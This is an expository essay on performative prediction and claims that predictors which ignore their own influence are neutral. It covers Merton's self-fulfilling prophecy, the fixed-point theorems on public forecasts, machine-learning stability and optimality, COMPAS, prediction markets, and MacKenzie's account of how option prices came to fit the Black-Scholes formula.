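# Claims of neutrality for predictors that disregard their own influence

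## How predictions change what they predict

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it is about. A bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The estimate is self-fulfilling because it helps bring about the outcome it predicts. A prediction is self-defeating if it helps prevent what it describes, as when a traffic app reports an empty road and sends drivers onto it.

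Engineers can build a predictor that ignores how its forecasts affect events and is designed only to make forecasts that match what happens. They may then say that it "just predicts", and that whoever only predicts is not responsible for the outcome. Sociologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have argued for and against this claim of neutrality. Their arguments build on an older debate about whether public forecasts of social events can be right at all.

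### The bank run and the doubt about public forecasts

The sociologist Merton (1948) introduced the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a parable set in 1932. The fictional Last National Bank is flourishing and can quickly turn a large part of its assets into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the withdrawals make the bank insolvent.

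Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. By this definition, the idea has to start out false. Without the rumour, the bank would have survived for years, but anyone who spread the rumour could later cite the bank's closure as proof that they had been right. Merton called this a "reign of error". He thought self-fulfilling prophecies were unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Machine-learning researchers have since widened the idea, and call a prediction performative if it changes the odds of the outcome at all, whether or not it was false to begin with.

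The essay's main subject was racial discrimination, and the bank example served to introduce it. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took jobs from employers facing strikes, and the unionists counted this as evidence for their claim. To tell cause from effect, Merton looked at industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers, and found that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared there. The unionists' observations could not have settled the question, because they had only seen what happened under exclusion.

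Merton set aside the opposite case in a footnote: the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event fails to happen. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, had based an argument on such predictions twenty years earlier, in his 1928 book on economic forecasting. He later described the book as dealing with the "virtual impossibilities of prediction" (MacTutor, *Oskar Morgenstern*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern field, summarise his argument that any economic forecast published with authority and reach will cause economic activity that alters the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. Morgenstern held that this difficulty affects predictions about the social world in general and that better statistics would not remove it.

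A forecaster who adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reaction will have to adjust it again, because people will react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end. In an invented election, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers that share by half a point, because complacent supporters stay at home. A pollster who publishes 60 will see a result of 55. Publishing 55 would have produced 57.5, and publishing 57.5 would have produced 56.25, so every forecast in the series is wrong.

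### Why some public forecast can come true

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, found a way out of the regress. Simon wrote about elections, in which voters may shift toward the leader or the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about market prices. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect because the forecaster keeps it to himself, from a public prediction, which people can act on. They asked when a public prediction will still come true after people have acted on it.

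P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast P* comes true if R(P*) = P*, in which case the forecast and the outcome form an equilibrium. The 1954 proofs show that at least one P* exists if R is bounded and continuous, meaning roughly that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. Mark the published forecast along the bottom of the square and the outcome up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point at which forecast and outcome agree. Now draw the response curve R from left to right. At the left edge the forecast is 0, and since no outcome can be lower than 0, the curve begins on the diagonal or above it. At the right edge the forecast is 1, no outcome can be higher, and so the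 curve ends on the diagonal or below it. A pencil that stays on the paper cannot get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it, and wherever it touches, the forecast comes true. (It may touch in several places, in which case several forecasts would each come true.)

In the invented election, the curve meets the diagonal at 56⅔. Because that forecast is 6⅔ points above 50, publishing it lowers the candidate's result by 3⅓ points, from 60 to 56⅔. The pollster who publishes it will be exactly right, despite having changed the result.

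The curve has to cross the diagonal at P* whether or not successive corrections lead there. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that the forecaster finds P* by repeating the corrections until they settle down, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. If each point forecast above 50 lowered the candidate's result by 1.2 points instead of half a point, and each point below 50 raised it by as much, the corrected forecasts would run 60, 48, 62.4, 45.1 and keep swinging wider. A forecast of about 54.5 would still come true.

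This result may not fully answer Morgenstern's doubt. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction, and that making a forecast public added little to them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this conclusion assumes a great deal. To work out P*, the forecaster must know the whole curve R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and every degree of belief gives a different P*. The right forecast may exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. A slightly wrong forecast may also do harm. Palacio-Vera cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which the price swings less and less until it settles if the public forecast is perfect and suitable stability conditions hold, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast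 is imperfect.

Palacio-Vera also separates two kinds of people whom the 1954 models did not distinguish. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible, because the announcement itself determines what people do. The forecaster then needs credibility more than knowledge, so a successful forecast may not be a sign of insight.

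The continuity condition excludes some ordinary situations. Suppose everyone in a town goes to the beach if it is forecast to be less than half full, and stays away otherwise. A forecast below one half fills the beach and any other forecast empties it, so no forecast comes true. A correct forecast may also fail to exist because of uncertainty. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, where a forecast has to be statistically correct. Unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data, there may be no such forecast, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

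The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the forecasts they showed to exist, as Perdomo (2025) observes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Perdomo shows that an algorithm that learns from observed outcomes and may choose its forecasts partly at random can reach valid forecasts efficiently, even where outcomes respond discontinuously to forecasts, though such forecasts can perform very badly by other measures. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that publishing a forecast must falsify it, but he was right that publication changes the outcome being forecast, which is consistent with the 1954 replies.

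### The machine-learning framework

Economists absorbed these results, but for decades machine learning theory continued to assume that a model's predictions don't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption and founded the field of the same name. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a few ways the setting differs from that of the 1950s. A model makes a separate prediction for each person, based on that person's features, instead of one central forecast about the economy. People may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes, as when loan applicants change their payment habits to suit a credit model. The model also comes from a limited family of formulas, which may not contain a perfect one.

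A predictor in this framework is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes a person's features x and returns a forecast of the outcome y. A loss function scores each forecast against the actual outcome, with lower scores for better forecasts. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of predictor θ on people drawn from a distribution D, which specifies how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. In ordinary machine learning, D is fixed and the task is to find the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D).

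Perdomo and colleagues put a function in place of the fixed D. They call it the distribution map:

θ ↦ D(θ)

For each predictor θ, D(θ) is the data that the world will produce once that predictor is in use. D does not specify how the predictor changes the data, whether through interest rates, police patrols or applicants who game the system. It also does not depend on which predictors were used before, so the same predictor produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. The deployer, such as a bank or a court, generally does not know D and sees D(θ) only for the predictors it has tried. Merton's unionists likewise had data on what happened when they excluded workers, but none on what would happen if they admitted them.

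Performative risk is a predictor's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The predictor appears twice in this formula, once as the thing being scored and once as a cause of the data used to score it. A deployer can therefore lower the predictor's performative risk either by forecasting the existing world better or by moving the world to a state that is easier to forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

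In practice, deployers who notice that their data have drifted usually retrain. They collect the data that arrived while the current predictor θₜ was in use, fit the best predictor to those data, deploy it, and start again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Each round of retraining treats the latest data as given. The engineers don't need to explain why the data changed, and the procedure doesn't account for the effect the next predictor will have. Retraining is therefore the standard example of a method that disregards its own influence.

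A predictor is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged:

θ_S = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

No alternative does better than a stable predictor on the data that the stable predictor produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because none of the data the deployer gets back contradicts what it already believes.

A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

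θ_O = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

The two formulas are similar but compare predictors on different data. The test for stability holds the data fixed at D(θ_S) and evaluates other predictors on them, whereas the test for optimality evaluates each predictor on the data its own deployment would produce. An optimal predictor therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, and in general neither property implies the other.

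Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a deployer can confirm stability from the data it currently observes, by refitting the model and checking whether the result is the same. To confirm optimality, it would have to know how every other candidate would perform on the data that candidate's own deployment would produce, which would require exploring the whole distribution map. This difference partly explains why deployers end up at stable points without having chosen them.

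Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved (strongly convex) and if small changes in the predictor cause small enough changes in the data. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable predictor by at least a constant factor. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under somewhat different conditions, stable and optimal predictors are close together, and the less predictions influence the data, the closer they are.

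### A worked example: the biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each person belongs to one of two groups, with x = +1 or x = −1; let the groups be equal in size. The outcome occurs with probability

½ + μx + εθx

and the forecast is

½ + θx.

Here μ is half the gap that would exist between the groups if forecasts had no influence, θ is half the gap between their forecasts, and ε is how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. For example, the outcome might be that a borrower repays a loan. A better forecast gets the borrower a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier.

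Under squared error the best forecast for a group is the rate at which the outcome actually occurs in it. While predictor θ is in use, that rate in the group with x = +1 is ½ + μ + εθ, so retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. The process comes to rest when θ = μ + εθ, which gives the stable predictor:

θ_S = μ / (1 − ε)

For the optimal predictor, split the average squared error into two parts. One is the randomness of the outcome itself, which is ¼ − (μ + εθ)² and falls as the groups move apart, because a lopsided coin is easier to call than a fair one. The other is the squared gap between forecast and actual rate, (μ + εθ − θ)². Adding them gives

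PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and this is smallest at

θ_O = μ / (1 − 2ε).

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A predictor with θ = 0 gives everyone the same 50% forecast, so it does nothing to separate the groups. Retraining from there moves θ to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, approaching 0.143. Each round covers 70% of the remaining distance.

| Predictor | θ | Forecast for x = +1 | Actual rate for x = +1 | Gap between groups | Performative risk |
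|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for all | 0 | 50% | 60% | 20 points | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 26 points | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 28.6 points | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 35 points | 0.225 |

The stable predictor is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability p happen a share p of the time. The optimal predictor exaggerates, forecasting 75% where 67.5% occurs and 25% where 32.5% occurs. It still has the lower loss, because its forecasts push the groups further apart and make the outcomes less random, which lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it. Its advantage comes entirely from this influence on the outcomes. On the data that the stable predictor produces, the optimal predictor's loss would be 0.241, against 0.230 for the stable predictor.

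The stable predictor, like the optimal one, influences the outcomes it forecasts. If everybody received the same forecast, the groups would differ by 20 points. Under the stable predictor they differ by 28.6, so its use adds 8.6 points to a gap that it then forecasts correctly. Nobody who retrained the model was trying to widen the gap, and no step in the procedure rewarded widening it. The gap grew because lenders acted on the model's forecasts and the model was repeatedly refitted to the resulting data.

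The direction of the effect depends on how people use the forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are likely to graduate and give extra help to those with low forecasts. This corresponds to a negative ε in the coin model, with help moving from one group to the other. At ε = −0.3, the stable predictor shrinks the 20-point gap to 15.4 points, and its forecasts are again exactly right. The optimal predictor now understates the difference between the groups, forecasting 56.3% where 58.1% occurs. Students with low forecasts then get less help than under the stable predictor, and the gap shrinks only to 16.3 points, which makes graduation slightly easier to predict.

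## What it means to call a predictor neutral

In the coin example, nobody who retrained the lending model wanted a wider gap between the groups, and the gap widened anyway. Whether that makes the model neutral depends on what the word means. A predictor might be neutral in at least five ways:

- It is neutral in aim if nobody selected it for its effect on outcomes.
- It is neutral in effect if outcomes are the same as they would have been without it.
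- It is neutral in values if no one's preferences decide which outcome results.
- It is neutral in role if it only informs, and someone else decides what to do.
- It is neutral in accountability if its makers have to answer only for its accuracy.

The retrained lending model is neutral in its aim, which is accuracy, but not in its effects. Those who call it neutral argue that its makers are accountable only for its accuracy because that is all they tried to achieve.

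### A weather forecast, a bank-failure forecast and a credit score

A forecast of rain comes close to passing all five tests. Meteorologists choose a model because its forecasts match the weather. Publishing the forecast doesn't alter the clouds, nobody's preferences determine whether it rains, and farmers make up their own minds about when to harvest. It also seems fair to judge the forecaster on accuracy, since she can do harm mainly by giving a wrong or badly explained forecast.

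The rain forecast does so well because it doesn't affect whether it rains, not because a meteorologist makes it. A meteorologist who forecasts how many people a storm will injure can change that number, because people who hear the forecast may leave.

Suppose an economist announces that a named bank has a 70% chance of failing this year. She thinks the chance would have been 30% if she had said nothing, and her figure accounts for the depositors her announcement will frighten. Her forecast is neutral in aim, since she chose the figure she expected to be right. It is far from neutral in effect, because she estimates that the announcement itself adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Another economist who also thought the risk was 30% might announce 5% to keep depositors calm. Her forecast would not be neutral in aim, though it might save the bank.

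The size of the effect depends on who makes the forecast. *Performative Power in Science* points out that the same type of prediction can vary greatly in influence. A central bank's warning could start a bank run within hours, while the same words from an anonymous blogger could move no deposits.

The definition of neutrality in effect also counts some forecasts as neutral even though they cause the outcome they predict. In one such case, bad loans would have closed the bank in October, but the forecast causes a run that closes it in April. The bank fails this year either way, so the forecast meets the definition. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) calls such a prediction "operative", and reserves "transformative" for one whose outcome would not otherwise have happened. The two kinds are often hard to tell apart in practice, because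 doing so requires knowing what would have happened without the prediction.

The economist's forecast seems neutral in role because depositors decide for themselves whether to withdraw, but even a depositor who believes the bank is sound has a reason to get his money out before the others do. As for values, the economist's preferences did not set the figure, but she chose to publish it instead of taking it privately to the regulator, and that choice may determine whether the bank survives. If the bank then closes, anyone who judges her only on accuracy will count the closure in her favour.

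A credit score can pass the test of aim if its developer fits it to past repayments and keeps the version that predicts them best. It can easily fail if the developer instead tries several versions on live customers and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Each version is then judged on data that its own use produced, which is the test for a performatively optimal predictor. The chosen version may have won because it made borrowers easier to predict, even if nobody intended that.

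A credit score resembles the bank forecast more than the weather forecast, because a bad score can help cause the default it predicts. For this reason, the law scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom King and Mertens quote, conclude that such scoring needs a moral justification. A score may also affect how a lender records an outcome. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and so marks the exam generously, which makes the prediction come true even though the pupil did nothing differently. Similarly, a lender might be quicker to class a late payment as a default when the customer's score is low.

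Preferences shape a credit score well before any borrower sees it, because someone has to decide how many days late counts as a default and whose records the model should learn from. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* makes the general point that when public services allocate goods by statistical prediction, the choice of method partly determines whether the allocation is just.

Whether the score is neutral in role depends on how the lender uses it. The same score from the same developer can be neutral in role at a bank where a loan officer reads it, considers the application and makes the decision, but not at a bank where software converts it directly into an interest rate without human review.

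### The claim in use

Of the five kinds of neutrality, companies that sell or publish predictions tend to claim only the one or two that suit their business.

Northpointe, an American company, developed COMPAS, a questionnaire with software that scores people in the criminal justice system on their risk of reoffending. Its manual for staff, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), presents the score as advice that staff can override. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that the computer cannot take into account, and wants agencies to encourage them to "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk". But the guide also cites research that finds statistical assessment superior to human judgment, and Northpointe asks staff to record a reason for each override so that supervisors can monitor it.

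The guide gives less support to a claim of neutrality in values. COMPAS ranks each person from 1 to 10 against a group of other offenders that the agency selects, so the same answers could produce a different rank at another agency. Northpointe also writes that it could have built its violence scale so that only people with violent arrests scored high, but that such a scale would predict poorly. In its example, a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons scores only 3. If he were 25, and police had first arrested him at 16 instead of 33, he would score 8. A judge might think a man's record should count for more than his age. Northpointe's preference for accuracy is defensible, but it affects who gets stricter supervision.

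COMPAS isn't meant to be neutral in effect either. Northpointe designed it partly to help staff choose interventions that make reoffending less likely, so its use is meant to prevent some of the reoffending it predicts.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price, from 1 to 99 cents, serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The Daily Beast's *Polymarket defends profiting off war as suspicious accounts win big* quotes a note in which Polymarket defended its markets on the war after the United States and Israel bombed Iran in early 2026. Polymarket wrote that the promise of such markets is "accurate, unbiased forecasts for the most important events to society". In The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026), Kalshi's head of communications,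 Elisabeth Diana, said that people tell pollsters what they want to happen, but on a prediction market "you trade what you think will happen".

These are claims about aim, and to some extent about values, since a trader who bets on what he hopes will happen will lose money. They hold only if traders cannot influence the result. Both companies say their rules bar candidates and campaign staff from trading on their own races, and in August 2026 Kalshi announced that it had suspended a congressional candidate for three years for doing so.

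Kalshi cites its record as evidence of accountability. According to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026), the company says that events to which its markets give a 60% chance happen nearly 60% of the time. Both companies deny that they endanger elections. Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, worries that lopsided odds could keep voters at home. A calibration record doesn't address this concern, because it compares the odds with the actual result, not with what the result would have been without them. In medicine, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue for a broader test of models that guide treatment, one that measures their effects on decisions and patients.

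FiftyPlusOne, an American site that averages polls and forecasts elections, is more open about wanting its forecasts to have an effect. In explaining its 2026 model, the site says its main purpose is to protect public trust in polling. It reasons that readers who know how far polls have missed in the past will be less shocked by the next miss and will not give up on polls altogether. It pursues this aim by trying to be well calibrated, which does not require distorting any figure. Its fallback argument, which does not depend on neutrality, is that if smart people stop forecasting elections, only bad forecasts will be left. FiftyPlusOne also refuses to use market prices as an input, because traders already take account of statistical models like its own and the reasoning would become circular.

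### The argument for the claim

King and Mertens imagine asking a predictor to justify an outcome that her prediction brought about. She might reply that she was "just engaged in prediction", and that influencing things is no part of that activity. Spelled out as fully as possible, her reply has four premises:

1. The predictor aims only at accuracy.
2. It does not choose among outcomes.
3. Other people act on its forecasts freely, and know what they are acting on.
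4. A party that neither aims at an outcome, nor chooses it, nor carries it out does not answer for it.

On this argument, whoever supplies the predictor is not responsible for the outcomes of its forecasts. The argument is compatible with forecasts changing outcomes, so proof that they do is not enough to refute it. It is more plausible from a company that sells credit scores than from a bank that sets interest rates with its own model, because the bank brings about part of the outcome itself.

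Premise 1 is technical, and an engineer can check it by reading how the developer trains and selects the predictor. The premise is best supported under retraining, because no candidate model gains an advantage by influencing the data. A developer can show this from the code without asking anyone to trust its intentions.

There is also a good reason to want premise 1 to be true: a source that shades its forecasts soon stops being useful. Suppose the economist who announced 5% for a bank she believed had a 30% chance of failing does this regularly, so that half of her 5% forecasts are accurate and half are softened from 30%. Then 17.5% of the banks given the 5% figure will fail, unless the reassurance itself saves some of them. Depositors who work this out will start withdrawing from the sound banks too. An unshaded forecast can also serve people with opposing aims, such as a depositor, a regulator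 and a rival bank, whereas a shaded one serves the purpose the forecaster has picked for them. *Performative Paternalism* summarises the view of some philosophers of science who object on similar grounds to scientists using predictions to manipulate people.

King and Mertens strengthen this defence by arguing that a "prediction" no longer works as a prediction once everyone involved knows that somebody issued it only to bring about its outcome. A forecaster who wants to steer people by forecasting therefore has to hide that aim from at least some of them.

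Premise 2 is also technical, but examining the code alone cannot establish it, because it depends on how the world responds to forecasts. Its best defence is the case where only one forecast can come true. The pollster who publishes 56⅔ in the invented election has found that number much as one finds the solution to an equation. The convergence result of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extends this to machine learning. Where its conditions hold, the engineers' preferences about the outcome cannot influence the result through the starting point, though they can still influence it through the choice of what to predict and from which data. Where the conditions fail, there may be several stable predictors, and the premise then needs another defence.

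Whether premise 3 is true is an empirical question, and the answer differs between uses. In its favour, *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* emphasises that people respond to a forecast in pursuit of their own goals. They can also ignore it. *Requirement 3*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that professionals in criminal justice often keep risk tools from influencing their judgment. A former prosecutor told her they "didn't put much stock in it".

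However, the prosecutor's reason raises a problem for the premise. The prosecutor did not know how the tests were carried out or what data went into them, which is evidence that users act freely but also that they may not know what they are acting on. King and Mertens list several reasons for relying on a prediction that have little to do with the evidence behind it: the situation requires deference to the predictor, other people are relying on it, or someone has designed the process to use it. They also describe a common error, which they call a process mistake, of treating something as fixed when one's own activity influences it. A lender acts freely but makes this mistake if he believes that a score measures a fact about the borrower that is unaffected by the interest rate he is about to set.

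Premise 4, the moral premise, has support in ordinary practice. Few people would blame a doctor whose honest prognosis leads a patient to sell the house and travel, even if the patient later regrets it. If people who gave accurate information had to answer for everything others did with it, they would have reason to withhold or slant it, and others would lose the benefits of accurate information. The people who made the decisions would also be held less responsible for them.

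Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, nevertheless argue that developers and users of risk tools such as COMPAS have their own responsibilities, because the tools may affect whether defendants reoffend. Premise 4 also leaves out carelessness. The person who lit the bonfire did not choose or try to cause a forest fire, but most people would still hold that person answerable. A defender of the premise can reply that nobody else made a decision between the bonfire and the forest fire, whereas depositors and loan officers do make decisions after reading a forecast. On that reply, premise 4 applies to the forecaster only where premise 3 is true, so it does not excuse a developer who knows that the lender's software will set an interest rate directly from each score.

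## The critique from the sociology of economics

The argument for neutrality places the predictor outside the events it forecasts. Since the late 1990s, sociologists who study economics have argued that economic models often become part of the markets they describe. When traders and exchanges build a model into their routines, prices may come to resemble the model. The best-documented case is a formula for pricing stock options. It fitted prices only roughly when economists published it in 1973, well a few years later, and badly after the stock market crash of 1987.

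### From Austin's bets to Callon's markets

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for sentences that perform an action rather than report something. Saying "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, and it would be odd to ask whether the sentence is true. Austin contrasted these sentences with "constatives", such as "the door is open", which state facts.

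Austin then gave up the contrast. Ortmann explains in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* that Austin realised people who state facts are also doing something, such as informing or warning. He replaced the contrast with a distinction between what speakers do in saying something and what they bring about by saying it. An epidemiologist who tells ministers that an epidemic is growing may be issuing a warning, which Austin called an illocutionary act. If the ministers then close schools, that is a perlocutionary effect, and it depends on how they react. An economist's forecast that a bank will fail likewise takes effect through the depositors' reactions, not by convention.

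Michel Callon, a sociologist of science, applied Austin's word to economics as a whole, writing in 1998 that it "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" to mean any activity that analyses or equips markets, including accountancy and marketing.

The grain trade illustrates his point. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) describes how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago came to buy and sell wheat before it was harvested. Grain elevators mixed different farmers' crops in giant bins, and inspectors graded each bin. The bushel, once a unit of volume, became a unit of weight. A contract for 5,000 bushels of "Chicago No. 2 white winter wheat" could refer to something definite only after these changes. The grades described the grain, and the futures market depended on them.

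Economists sometimes change an economy on purpose. Between 1955 and 1964, Milton Friedman and his colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a group of Chilean economists, who later set out to rebuild Chile's economy on free-market lines, especially under General Pinochet. Their aims were not neutral. Callon's claim challenges the defence of neutrality more in cases where economists meant only to describe a market but changed it anyway.

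### Four grades of performativity

MacKenzie sorted such cases by what the use of a model changes. The weakest category is generic performativity, which means only that people in the economy use the model. For example, the United States government used game theory in its auctions of radio spectrum, but some critics suggest that the results would have been much the same without it. Similarly, the former prosecutor who had little faith in risk scores described how a court can use a tool that changes no decisions.

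Performativity is effective if using the model makes a difference. In the 1960s, financial economists argued that professional fund managers systematically failed to beat the market. From the early 1970s, firms launched index funds, which hold the shares in a market index and are now a major part of stock markets. Observation alone rarely establishes that using a model had such an effect.

In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using an economic model makes the economy more like the model. Index funds are a mild example. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of how share prices reflect risk, implies that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets. This implication was plainly false, and it troubled William Sharpe, who developed the model. The implication became less false as more people bought index funds.

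Counterperformativity is the reverse, where use makes the economy less like the model. Economists who tested whether share prices already reflect all available information found some patterns that investors could profit from. Investors traded on these patterns, and many of the patterns seem to have shrunk or disappeared. The published descriptions of them became less true for that reason. (The same trading made the theory of efficient markets truer, so whether a use counts as Barnesian or counterperformative depends on which description one has in mind.)

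MacKenzie avoided calling all this self-fulfilling prophecy, partly because Merton's term suggests that the belief was false or arbitrary at the start, which MacKenzie did not want to imply about finance theory. The term also suggests that the effect works through beliefs, whereas a model built into software or an office procedure can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

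*The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) adds that Merton's false idea has to become true, whereas Barnesian performativity only requires the world to move closer to the model. In experiments by Marwell and Ames (1981), people chose how much of their own resources to give to a shared good. A strict version of economic theory predicted that they would give nothing. Most groups gave between 40% and 60%, while economics graduate students gave about 20%. If their training caused the difference, it moved their behavior closer to the theory, although the prediction of zero was still wrong. Later studies disagree about whether economics makes students more self-interested or attracts students who already are.

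### How option prices came to fit a formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, and separately Robert C. Merton (an economist, and the sociologist's son), published a way to calculate what such an option should cost. Weatherall describes the resulting Black-Scholes formula as relating an option's theoretically "fair" price to its terms and market conditions.

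An option should cost as much as a mixture of shares and borrowed money that would pay exactly the same. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month, and that loans are free of interest. An option to buy the share at $100 will then pay either $10 or nothing. Someone could get the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5 of their own and buying half a share. Next month the half share will be worth $55 or $45, which leaves $10 or nothing after they repay the loan. The option should therefore cost $5. If it sold for $6, someone could sell the option, buy the half share with the same loan and keep $1 whatever happened, which traders call arbitrage.

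The $5 depends on how far the share price may move, not on how likely it is to rise. If the share could reach $120 or fall to $80, the same reasoning would give a price of $10. The full formula extends this to share prices that move continuously, so the trader has to keep adjusting the mixture. It assumes that trading costs nothing, that people can borrow and lend at the same rate, and that no trade is large enough to move prices.

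These assumptions were far from true in 1973, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened. The formula fit option prices only approximately at first, but the fit improved rapidly over the next few years. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed.

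The formula spread partly through sheets of calculated option values, which Black sold and traders carried onto the exchange floor. The sociologist Kieran Healy, who discussed MacKenzie's book in 2006, notes that other traders sometimes mocked the sheets' users as not man enough to work without them. The theory also made options more respectable. Many people had regarded them as gambling, and several American states had once outlawed them.

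Over the same period, brokers stopped charging fixed commissions, it became easier to buy shares on credit, and computers and communications became much faster. Each change brought the market closer to the one the formula assumes.

The formula needs an estimate of volatility, meaning how much the share price tends to fluctuate. Nobody can observe volatility directly, but anyone who knows an option's market price can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce that price. If the formula is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all give the same volatility. Economists therefore tested the formula's fit by checking whether a graph of this implied volatility against the strike price was a flat line.

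The financial economist Mark Rubinstein checked for this flat line in the exchange's transaction records. Meanwhile, traders were using the formula to find two options on the same share where one was cheap relative to the other. They then bought the cheap one and sold the expensive one, which they called spreading. Such trades push the two prices back into line, so the traders were removing the deviations Rubinstein was looking for.

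In Rubinstein's tests, the fit for 1976 to 1978 was good by the standards of social science, and it was even closer for the share-index options that exchanges introduced in the early 1980s. Variation in the prices of identical options limited how exact any fit could be. In a case Rubinstein presented as typical, Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50 while identical options on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, a spread of more than 7%. Rubinstein therefore used weighted averages, and he excluded the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought prices were artificial.

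On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 20%, and futures contracts on the index fell by 29%. The formula fitted much less well afterwards. *Recovering Stochastic Processes from Option Prices* reports that early tests more or less supported the formula's account of how share prices move, but that S&P 500 options have shown pronounced "volatility smiles" since the crash, meaning that the line is no longer flat. MacKenzie describes this pattern, also called the volatility skew, as durable.

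An application of option theory may have contributed to the crash. Fund managers used portfolio insurance, which involved selling as prices fell, to keep the value of their holdings above a chosen floor. The theory assumes that investors can sell without moving prices, but if many funds sell at once, they push prices down and trigger more selling. This would be a dramatic case of counterperformativity, but MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash.

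### How strong the evidence is

An economist might reply that the formula was correct and that traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie answers that traders who had learned the correct way to price options would not have abandoned it after 1987. This answer is good but not conclusive, because the crash may have taught traders that very large falls are more likely than the formula assumes, in which case they were still learning how to price options.

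Mixon (2009) compared option prices from before the modern models with prices in the twenty-first century, and found similar patterns in both, including the volatility skew. Mixon concludes that models and centralised exchanges did not fundamentally change how traders price options, although they brought the level of prices much closer to what the models give. Together with Rubinstein's tests, this suggests that the flat line temporarily departed from an older pattern while traders relied on the original formula. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, had already called the formula's performativity incomplete and historically specific.

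Healy accepts that the overlap between spreading and Rubinstein's test is the best evidence for Barnesian performativity, but finds the evidence ambiguous on most other points. Cheaper trading, faster computers and political campaigning all helped the options market, and sociologists can explain these without a new concept. Nor can the overlap alone explain the formula's success. Traders could have used a badly wrong formula in the same way, but they would have lost money and given it up.

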